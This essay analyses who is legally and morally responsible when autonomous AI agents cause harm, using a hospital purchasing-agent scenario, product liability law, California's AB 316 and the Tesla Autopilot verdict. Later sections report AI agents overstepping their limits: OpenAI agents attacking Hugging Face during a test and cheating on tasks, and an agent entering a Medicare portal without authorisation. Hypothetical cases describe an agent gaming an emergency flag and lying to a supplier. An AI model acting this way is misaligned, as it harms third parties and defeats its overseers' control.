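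The weapons rules point to the procurement office, which could have exercised its judgement months earlier by limiting the agent to approved suppliers. An American official might reasonably say that such a limit would have given the hospital an appropriate level of judgement, even if nobody approved individual orders. But the office set no such limit, so it cannot claim that its earlier judgement covered the choice of supplier.

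Responsibility can fairly pass to a person at a set moment only if they have a real chance to be ready by then. The Automated Vehicles Act requires a transition period long enough for the user to prepare and take control, but the hospital's approval gate has no equivalent. To treat each click as a transfer of responsibility, the hospital would at least have to limit how many orders the gate can send one manager in a day.

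## Who is liable when an autonomous agent causes harm

The patient whose infection followed the torn gloves cannot sue the purchasing agent, because it owns nothing and courts do not recognise software as a party. She has to find a person or company that owes her compensation. What she must prove depends on whom she sues and on what legal grounds, and she may not need to show that anyone deserves blame.

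### Contracts that software makes

The hospital has to pay for the gloves even though nobody there knew about the order. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each one. Section 14 allows these programs to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. In their official comments, the drafters called the program a tool of whoever uses it. They also foresaw programs that learn from experience and devise their own instructions, and expected courts to read the definition broadly enough to include them.

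The hospital would probably have to pay even if the supplier restriction had been on and the agent had bypassed it, since a supplier cannot see a customer's settings. Otherwise any buyer could escape a bad bargain by blaming its software. But the hospital has a claim against the supplier, because the gloves were worse than the listing promised.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. It argued that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy, and that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British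 Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It also decided the case on negligence, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Still, a higher court seems unlikely to accept that a company can give customers software to use and not be responsible for what it tells them.

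None of this compensates the patient, who was not a party to the glove contract.

### Carelessness and the employer's liability

To win a negligence claim, the patient has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her injury. A hospital owes its patients this duty.

Learned Hand, an American judge, wrote a well-known formula for reasonable care in 1947. A person is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

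*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose vetting a new supplier takes 300 euros of staff time, one unvetted supplier in fifty sends gloves that injure a patient, and the average injury costs 40,000 euros. *B* is the 300 euros plus the cost of any operations the hospital has to postpone during the vetting. *P* × *L* is 800 euros, so the hospital should have vetted the supplier if *B* was less than that. With six days of stock left, a court would want to know how long vetting takes and whether an approved supplier could have delivered.

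Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, and courts in many countries weigh them without a formula. The hospital's own vetting rule would be useful evidence because it shows the hospital considered the precaution worth taking.

The hospital would gain little by arguing that the agent was unpredictable. In negligence it is usually enough that the defendant could have foreseen the *kind* of harm, and harm from bad supplies is familiar. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, expect agents to strain negligence law in other ways, because many parties contribute to what an agent does and claimants may struggle to prove that anyone could have prevented the harm. In the glove case one setting would have prevented it, so the harder problem is dividing the fault between the office that left the setting off and the company that set it to off by default.

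The patient can sue the hospital whether the procurement office, the supply manager, or both were at fault. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them with care.

Some lawyers would extend this doctrine to the agent itself. If a human buyer had carelessly bought the same gloves, the patient could have claimed from the hospital without proving that management was at fault. It seems unfair to weaken her claim because the hospital replaced the buyer with software, especially since the hospital gets the savings and can insure against the risk.

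Vicarious liability is difficult to apply here because it normally requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. A court could instead ask whether a reasonable human buyer would have placed the order, but it would then have to decide what that buyer knew. The agent had never received the vetting rule, but a competent new buyer would have asked whether there was one. The court would also have to decide who the "employer" was, since the hospital gave the instructions but the software company built the agent and may update it every month.

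### The gloves and the software as products

The patient can also claim under product liability law, which in the European Union applies regardless of fault, according to Inside Privacy. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the rules that member states have shared since 1985.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to software, which the 1985 rules did not clearly cover. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software that customers use over the internet, and AI systems among the products in scope. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

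The patient could therefore claim over two products. Surgical gloves that tear during an operation are a straightforward case, and if their manufacturer is outside the EU, she can usually claim from the importer. The claim over the software is harder, and either side might win it. The company could reply that its agent did what the hospital had configured it to do and that the manual explained the supplier restriction. She could answer that some customers predictably leave the default setting unchanged, and that a product for buying medical supplies should come with the safer default. She would also have to show a causal link between the default and her infection.

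Two provisions deal with products that change after sale. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability, if any, to keep learning. A manufacturer can no longer escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, if the cause was a software update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, within its control. Suppose the company's March update made the agent give more weight to fast delivery, so it began using unknown suppliers. The company would be as responsible for that change as for the original version.

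Proof is easier as well. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes new rights of access to evidence and presumptions that the defendant can rebut. In outline, they work like this:

1. The patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs.
3. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
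4. If it complies but the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is *likely*. The court then presumes it.
5. The company can try to disprove whatever the court has presumed.

In most countries, the company's defences include arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. An agent's surprising behaviour is not enough to prove this. For example, a test with an unfamiliar supplier in the catalogue would have revealed that the purchasing agent might buy from one.

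As the European Parliament notes, the Directive covers damage to natural persons, so the hospital cannot use it to recover its own losses.

The Directive's original text applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December. The older rules still govern products sold before then. Member states also have to write the Directive into national law, and Baird (2026) counted only three that had done so by September, with drafts in twelve more. The delay could matter a great deal to a patient in a country that misses the deadline, because a directive alone does not give one private party a claim against another.

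The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made negligence claims easier to prove, for example by letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. The patient's negligence claim against the hospital therefore still depends on ordinary national rules, although her product claim against the software company has become easier.

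American product law comes mostly from the states. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests Florida's courts use. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger, and whose omission made the product not reasonably safe. An obvious alternative design for the purchasing agent is the same product with the restriction on by default.

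US law is less settled on whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot and a teenager's death. The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement from supporters of the plaintiff, treats the ruling as a turning point, but the ruling came early in the case, before any trial.

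### The defence that California abolished

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". A company that sells or uses an agent therefore cannot argue in California that the agent's choice was an independent cause of the harm, although a free and informed human choice can be one.

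The Senate committee cited Air Canada's attempt to use this defence, but said no defendant was known to have won with it. Another analysis for the California Legislature calls the bill largely preemptive. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, compared the defence to a negligent dog owner blaming the dog. The institute pointed out that AI has no liability insurance or bank account, so an injured person would have nobody to collect from.

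TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, two business groups, worried that courts would read AB 316 as excluding all evidence about what an AI system did. The final text expressly allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts stresses that AB 316 does not create strict liability, so the patient would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

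So in California the software company could not argue in its defense that the agent chose the supplier. It could still blame the hospital for leaving the restriction off, or argue that it could not have foreseen such a purchase. The foreseeability argument is close to the one AB 316 abolishes. A defendant may still cite Matthias's point that learning machines are unpredictable as evidence that it could not have foreseen the harm. AB 316 only bars it from using the agent's autonomy as a defense in itself. Courts will have to decide how much the two arguments differ.

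By November 2026, no published ruling appears to have decided who is liable when an autonomous agent causes harm. A likely source of one is the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a group of suits against OpenAI that a California Superior Court judge coordinated in February. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve suits. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The February order organised the litigation but did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

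### Dividing the fault

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a jury can divide fault between a machine's maker and the person who should have been supervising it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

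In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. The compensatory awards against it, as given in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), were $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. These are Tesla's shares of larger losses, which we can recover by dividing by 0.33:

| | Whole loss | Tesla's 33% | The remaining 67% |
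|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million | $39.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million | $46.9 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total damages to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber of Commerce, supporting Tesla on appeal, replies that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator. It warns that manufacturers will leave out safety features if adding one exposes them to claims that they should have added more. But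 a feature that takes over most of the driving also makes it easier for drivers to stop watching the road, so requiring manufacturers to address that new danger does not seem unreasonable.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This doesn't follow, because a company with a third of the fault may still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. Whether Tesla did depends on its own conduct.

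The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported the plaintiffs' reply that Autopilot's marketing had misled McGee about its safety. On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

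Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three state attorneys general want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. A cap based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. A cap based on the whole loss would be $387 million, so the $200 million punitive award could stand.

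In Florida, each responsible party pays only its own share, whereas many legal systems let the victim collect the full amount from any one of them. This difference could matter more to our patient than how the court divides responsibility. Suppose her losses are 100,000 euros and a court assigns 50% to the glove supplier, 35% to the hospital and 15% to the software company. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, she gets 50,000 euros under Florida's rule. Under the other rule, she can collect all 100,000 from the hospital, which then has to recover what it can from the supplier and the software company.

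### Why motive seldom matters

Courts usually ask what a person intended and what risks she took, but seldom why she acted. A man who kills his dying father out of pity has still killed him intentionally, and in most countries that is murder. His motive may help prove that he did it or reduce his sentence. Discrimination law is one exception. In some countries, an employer may dismiss someone for no good reason, but not because of her race.

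One reason for this is that people have less control over their motives than over their acts. Another is that citizens disagree about which motives are good, and many do not want the state to punish people for having the wrong ones. A third, practical reason is that the victim suffers the same injury whatever the motive.

The agent's basic concerns, such as whether it liked fast suppliers for their own sake, would hardly affect the patient's claim. Its motives could still matter as evidence of risk. If the software company had noticed in testing that the agent favoured speed even when nobody was in a hurry, and had sold it anyway, the company could hardly call the glove order unforeseeable.

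Liability is harder to assign when it depends on intent. Suppose the purchasing agent falsely tells a supplier that the hospital has a cheaper offer, and the supplier cuts its price. A human buyer who knowingly did this might have committed fraud. The agent may even have written in its log that there was no such offer, but it is disputed whether that sentence records any belief or intention. If fraud requires a person who knew about the lie, there may have been no fraud, because nobody at the hospital knew.

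In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged two cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer had known, because the programs were deterministic and did only what he had written. This approach is much less helpful with a language model whose developers did not write its rules for bargaining.

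In 2024 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed treating AI systems as risky agents without intentions. Courts would judge an AI system's behaviour by objective standards, much as they already judge people for negligence, and hold the humans who build and use it to a duty to reduce the risk. The supplier could then claim if the hospital knew, or should have known, that the agent it used was prone to bluffing. This seems sensible for compensation, but it is less satisfactory for serious crimes, where we punish people partly because they meant to do harm, and carelessness with a machine is usually a lesser wrong.

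### Liability by level of autonomy

Soder and colleagues propose that courts use five levels of agent autonomy to help decide who is liable. At levels 1 and 2, the agent performs narrow tasks under close oversight, and its user remains largely liable. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to shift to developers and to companies that build agents into other products. At level 5, where the agent decides and acts with hardly any human intervention, developers and providers bear more of the responsibility. They base the proposal on Britain's law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

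One advantage of the proposal is that developers would know in advance what they might have to pay for, which would encourage them to build approval gates, logs and ways to stop an agent. Soder and colleagues also suggest special insurance that pays victims promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible, so the patient would not have to wait while the hospital and the company argued about a default setting.

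However, a hospital can choose how autonomous its purchasing agent is, whereas a car's owner cannot choose this for a self-driving feature. On the same day, the hospital's agent needed a signature for a 12,000-euro order but not for the gloves. If a high autonomy level moved liability to the developer, the hospital could reduce its own liability by removing the approval requirement, which would reward careless configuration. Soder and colleagues partly address this problem by recommending guidelines on users' responsibility for configuration. But a court would then have to find out who controlled which setting, and once it knew that, the autonomy level would add little to the decision about liability.

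The levels could also be too rigid for agents with little autonomy. Autopilot required constant supervision, so a strict version of the scheme would have placed all the liability for the Key Largo crash on McGee, but the jury assigned a third of it to Tesla. The levels may work better as a presumption that the parties can rebut with evidence about who could have prevented the harm.

### Could the agent itself be liable?

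Companies can own property, make contracts and be sued without having minds, so legislators could in principle give an AI agent some of the same powers and duties. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", and many robotics and legal experts publicly opposed the idea.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, defend a more limited version. They regard personhood as a set of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. An agent could make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote, and nobody would need to settle whether it was conscious.

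Their main example is an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there is no owner to sue. They compare the agent to a ship, which maritime law allows a claimant to sue directly because shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can seize and sell the ship to pay the claim. It might similarly seize an agent's money or order someone to stop its software.

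The usual objection is that personhood would shield owners. The Senate committee's analysis of AB 316 quotes a 2023 article by Michael Duffy, who warns that people and companies that profited from developing AI might avoid liability for the harm it does. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would have had this effect. If the purchasing agent were a legal person with 5,000 euros in its account, and its liability replaced the hospital's, a patient with losses of 100,000 euros would bear 95,000 herself.

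Maritime law also gives the objection some support. Since 1851, American law has let a shipowner who was not personally at fault limit many claims to the ship's value *after* the accident. The owners of the *Titanic* invoked this rule after the sinking, when little remained of the ship except its lifeboats.

Leibo and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents whose owner is dead or impossible to identify. The objection has less force there, since nobody is left to shield. But a special rule for ownerless agents would give owners a reason to disappear, for instance by releasing an agent anonymously and moving its earnings elsewhere each night. Agents are also easier to copy and hide than ships. Legislators could require every agent to carry insurance before it may trade, which would protect victims much better than the right to sue an empty account. But they could just as well require the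 person who starts the agent to carry that insurance, without making the agent a legal person.

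## Whether responsibility follows the level of autonomy

A court can make the hospital pay for the patient's injury without deciding how autonomous its purchasing agent was. Many people still expect responsibility and autonomy to be connected. If software chose the glove supplier, it seems natural to hold the hospital less responsible than if an employee had chosen it, or to blame the company that built the software. Four common claims about this connection often lead to different conclusions about the same harm.

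### Decline, fixing, authority and shift

The *decline* claim is that human responsibility falls as the machine's autonomy rises. Matthias and Sparrow hold versions of it because they think people lose control over machines that learn or choose for themselves.

The *fixing* claim is that each person is responsible for the levels she fixed. The supply manager would be responsible for the goal, the procurement office for the limits it set, and the software company for whatever priorities the agent acquired from the company's training. Baum and colleagues come close to this view when they hold the principal responsible for an incomplete agenda and the provider responsible for software that ignores the agenda.

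Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, derives a more general principle from Promise Theory, a theory of cooperation between independent parties. One of its rules is that nobody can make a promise on another party's behalf. Burgess infers that parties that make their own decisions are responsible for them, while a tool that makes none is fully determined by its user. On this view, a language model is responsible for how it answers a prompt, and the software around the model is responsible for whether to act on the answer.

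The *authority* claim is that responsibility stays with whoever can revoke or override what the agent does. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theory of governed agency from September 2026, distinguishes two such powers. A principal gives the agent a mandate, permission to act on the principal's behalf, and can revoke it. An owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down. The principal is answerable for the agent's behaviour while a mandate is in force, and the current owner is responsible when there is none. Suppose the software company ran the purchasing agent on its own servers. The hospital would be answerable for the agent's orders, but if the hospital revoked the mandate and the agent kept ordering, the company would be responsible.

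The *shift* claim is that responsibility moves from user to deployer to developer as the level of autonomy rises. Soder and colleagues propose something similar for liability.

Some of the disagreement is about what "responsibility" means. Matthias and Sparrow focus mainly on blame, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* on answerability, and Soder and colleagues on compensation. But a claim that identifies the wrong party as responsible is a poor guide in any of these senses.

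### The same gloves at four levels

We can compare the claims by varying how much the agent decides. In each version below, the agent buys the same gloves and the same patient develops an infection.

- Action: the procurement office wrote a complete procedure, which told the agent to use the new supplier whenever the usual one was late.
- Plan: the agent chose the supplier, as in the original case.
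- Goal: the procurement office set only broad concerns, such as safety and price. The agent decided to build up a reserve of gloves and bought them from the new supplier.
- Motive: after a year of purchasing, the agent had come to favour suppliers that treat their workers well, and it chose the new supplier for that reason.

| Highest level the agent decided | Decline | Fixing | Authority | Shift |
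|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The hospital, fully | The procurement office, for choosing the supplier | The hospital | The supply manager |
| Plan | The hospital, but less | The manager for the goal and the office for its limits, but no person for the supplier | The hospital | The hospital |
| Goal | The hospital, slightly | The office for the concerns it set, but no person for the reserve or the supplier | The hospital | The hospital and the software company |
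| Motive | No one | No one, or the company if its training led to the new concern | The hospital | The software company |

The shift claim is already wrong at the action level, because the supply manager did not write the procedure. Counting the whole hospital as the user would make the user and the deployer the same, so the first shift of responsibility, from user to deployer, could not happen.

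Leaving more to the software can reduce the office's blame for a particular choice while increasing its blame for careless delegation. The office chose the supplier in the action version and nobody there did in the plan version, so one reason for blaming the office disappears. But the office also decided how much to leave to the software, and leaving more to it calls for more care. The level of autonomy does not determine which change is larger, so handing over more does not necessarily make the hospital less responsible, contrary to the decline claim.

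The decline and shift claims conflict most sharply over the developer. In the motive version, the developer has less control over the agent's concerns than in any other version, yet under the shift claim it is most responsible there. A defender could say that only the developer could have kept those concerns stable or tested whether they would drift. If true, that is a good reason to hold the developer responsible, but it is based on who could have prevented the harm, not on the agent's level of autonomy.

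Under the authority claim, the same party is responsible at every level of autonomy. The patient can therefore demand an explanation without knowing how the agent worked, but the claim doesn't identify who inside the hospital was at fault.

### A user who fixes nothing

Suppose the manager of a small clinic connects the agent to the clinic's bank account, types "sort out our supplies" and goes on holiday for three weeks. She sets no budget, names no suppliers and asks nobody to read the log. The agent buys gloves that injure a patient.

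She seems to be the most careless person involved, but the decline claim implies that she bears little responsibility because the agent had so much freedom. The fixing claim implies the same because she fixed almost nothing, and the shift claim implies that the developer is to blame.

The fixing claim should be amended to say that people answer both for what they fixed and for what they left open but should have fixed. In the Live Science article *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Loris Degioanni, the technology chief of the security company Sysdig, says that much apparent autonomy is really an agent filling gaps that people left. But to decide whether someone was at fault for a particular gap, we have to know whose job it was to close it. The clinic's manager had that job, but her instructions don't show this because she wrote so little.

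Burgess's theory gives a better answer. Under his Downstream Principle, the party that receives a service is responsible for accepting it, because that party chooses whether to rely on it. The clinic's manager did not have to accept whatever the agent did with the account.

Without a further condition, though, this principle applies to too many people. The storeroom worker who unpacked the gloves was downstream of the agent, the surgeon who wore them was further downstream, and the patient was last. Accepting something makes a person responsible only if she had a fair chance to check it and refuse. Burgess also gives "ultimate responsibility" to the agent for shielding users from harm, "ultimate responsibility" to the agent's owner, and "final responsibility" to the end user for using the service at all. But he allows negligence by any of them to shift the blame, and negligence may matter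 more in deciding such cases than their place in the chain.

The authority claim correctly identifies the clinic as responsible, because the clinic could have stopped the agent at any time. If its manager had also given away the power to stop the agent, she should still be held responsible, just as a driver who removed his brakes would be. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* requires every agent to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down, so someone would still be responsible. But to explain why the manager is at fault, we have to ask who *should* have kept authority.

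### A developer who could not foresee the act

Now suppose the software company trained the agent to favour fast delivery and tested it carefully. The agent discovers that one approved supplier gives priority to orders marked "emergency", so it marks every order that way, which nobody at the company had foreseen. Another hospital's real emergency order arrives late, and a patient there is harmed.

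The agent chose only its means, so under the shift claim responsibility falls on the hospital that deployed it, even though the agent's preference for speed came from the company. The decline claim partly excuses both the hospital and the company. Under the fixing claim, the company is responsible for the motive behind the trick, which seems a better place to start.

But shaping a motive doesn't make the company blameworthy for everything the agent does because of it. Blame depends partly on whether the company could have foreseen the *kind* of act. Agents are now known to get round obstacles to what their training rewarded, so a developer can expect some trick without knowing which. If the company took reasonable precautions against such tricks, it may be strictly answerable to the second patient but not at fault. If it ignored the problem, not having predicted this exact trick is a poor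 excuse.

### A harm with many small causes

Five checks might have kept a bad batch of gloves from reaching the patient: the supplier's inspection, the software's filter, the procurement office's vetting, the manager's review of the log, and a test of a few gloves in the storeroom. Suppose the checks are independent, and each misses a bad batch one time in ten when done properly and one time in two when done sloppily.

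| How the checks are done | Chance that a bad batch gets through |
|---|---|
| All properly | 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 |
| One sloppily | 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 |
| All sloppily | 0.5⁵ = 0.03125, or 1 in 32 |

Someone who assumes everyone else is careful will think her own sloppiness hardly matters, since the chance is still only 1 in 20,000. If all five reason this way and become sloppy, the chance is more than 3,000 times what it would be if they were all careful.

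The agent's autonomy is the same in all three rows, so neither the decline claim nor the shift claim can explain the difference in responsibility. Under the amended fixing claim, each party has a small fault, but none of these faults seems proportionate to the injury. The authority claim is strongest here because the hospital controlled the agent and ran three of the five checks, so it was best placed to notice that the checks had all become sloppy. It should answer for the whole arrangement, and the other parties should answer for their parts.

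Official advice on AI agents also divides precautions among many parties. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, tells individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a human review the agents' actions. It tells online services to prepare for agents that exploit weaknesses, and software makers to check their products' security. Each precaution helps, but with so many parties involved, each party can assume that another will catch the problem.

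### How people judge human and machine

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked whether people's judgements of responsibility change with an AI's autonomy. Participants recruited online in the UK and the US read a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In the main study, about 160 people in three groups rated the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100. In the first group's story, the user told the AI to make money by hacking. In the second, the user told it only to make money, and the AI chose hacking. In the third, the AI decided for itself to seek power and hacked the accounts to pay for it.

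| Who chose | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Effect size | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 82.0 | 62.2 | 0.52 | 86.7 | 47.4 | 0.96 |
| User chose goal, AI chose means | 50.9 | 79.5 | 0.69 | 49.7 | 73.7 | 0.48 |
| AI chose both | 48.0 | 78.1 | 0.58 | 49.4 | 73.2 | 0.44 |

The effect size here is the average difference between each person's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

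These results give weaker support than they first appear to for the decline claim as a description of how people think. Almost all of the fall in the user's ratings came when the AI gained plan autonomy. Giving it goal autonomy as well made no significant difference to how much people thought each party caused the outcome. The user's request also changed when the AI gained plan autonomy, from a crime to something innocent, so his lower ratings may reflect his innocence more than the AI's autonomy.

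Another of their studies, with 160 people, added a developer who had either ignored security test results or skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the AI chose the means, but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. The developer's causality and blame ratings did not differ significantly between low and medium autonomy, so the study found no sign of the shift claim in people's judgements. This is a weak test, though, because the developer's conduct also differed between the low and medium autonomy versions.

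People seem to judge differently when they don't know who did what. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 302, 602, 296 and 601 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either a person and an AI or two people, and the story didn't show which member had caused the mistake. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

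They consistently gave the person a larger share when the teammate was an AI. In the first experiment, where participants imagined being on the team, they gave themselves 47.8 points with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one, an effect size of 0.24. When they judged someone else in the second experiment, the shares for a serious mistake were about 65 and 51, an effect size of 0.71. The remaining effects lay between these two. (These effect sizes compare separate groups, so they are not directly comparable with Carro and Lagnado's.)

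Participants in the second experiment also considered the person more autonomous than the AI. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which an AI teammate raised the person's share of responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people hold the human responsible because they think the AI is more constrained. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen autonomy ratings that fit the answer they had just given.

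The two papers can be reconciled. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had chosen the crime, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues did not specify the cause, and their participants apparently assumed that the human had more freedom. In both papers, people tended to assign more responsibility to the party they saw as more autonomous.

### Why these judgements are not verdicts

A third result from Carro and Lagnado is a good reason for caution. They gave 160 other people a version in which the AI consisted of a language model and a separate tool that carried out its instructions. When the AI chose the means, the user's average causality rating was 25.0 in this version, compared with 50.9 when the story presented the AI as one system, and his blame rating was 28.2 instead of 49.7. The user made the same innocent request in both versions, and it is hard to see why splitting the software into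 two parts should make him less responsible.

People may also be wrong about the facts. Participants who assume that the AI in a story was tightly constrained are making a reasonable guess, but an investigator can look up the AI's settings. A blame rating of 74 for an AI shows that people are willing to blame it, but doesn't establish that it can deserve blame.

Such judgements are still useful. Philosophers also test theories against what people think about particular cases, and Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. Their results may help predict whether jurors would blame a hospital less if its lawyers described its agent as several separate programs. But a judgement should count for more when people would still make it knowing the facts, and when it depends on something that matters, such as whether the user asked for a crime.

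### Responsibility for the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI developed the agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, deployed them and gave them their tasks, so there was no other party to which responsibility could move under the shift claim. The authority claim also implies that OpenAI was responsible, because it was both principal and owner.

The fixing claim gives a more detailed answer. OpenAI set tasks that were often impossible, built isolation that failed and trained its models in a way that reinforced cheating. It had also instructed them to use only the specified method, so in a sense it had fixed the plan. But an instruction an agent can break is weaker than a barrier it cannot get past, and people who test how well software breaks into systems have good reason to provide that barrier. How much blame OpenAI deserves depends partly on how much it knew about its models'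 cheating before the test.

Only the claim that human responsibility declines as agents become more autonomous offers OpenAI much of an excuse, since the agents chose the attack themselves. An expert whose reaction Scimex (2026) published rejected this defence, saying that "The AI went rogue" must not shift responsibility away from the institutions behind such systems. That seems right, because if the agents' choices excused the company, companies would be safest, legally and morally, when testing the agents they could control least.

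The attack also exposes a problem with the Downstream Principle. Burgess treats a tool as responsible for allowing the access that an agent requests. Taken literally, this makes Hugging Face responsible for letting the attackers in. The principle makes sense between parties that have agreed to deal with each other, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A householder with a weak lock may have been imprudent, but that does not make the burglar less responsible.

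### The Medicare portal

A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system after OpenAI asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it was an internal agent without public models' usual safeguards. After failing to obtain non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It got in on 18 June and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told officials that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records or personal information.

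OpenAI had set the goal and the agent chose the means, as in the glove case. Edison, in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, quotes the company as saying that the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". This may well be true, but it is only a partial defence. The hospital had not authorised purchases from unvetted suppliers either, but it was responsible because it had failed to make that rule effective. OpenAI likewise has to explain why an agent that could break into a website was running without the usual safeguards.

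OpenAI did not deny responsibility when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He called the breach accidental and apologised, mainly for the company's response. He also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't reduce OpenAI's responsibility for its own agent.

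The power to stop an agent is of little use to someone who doesn't know what it is doing. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs. The authority claim still explains why OpenAI had to answer for the breach, since the company controlled the agent and held its records. Kwon agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it.

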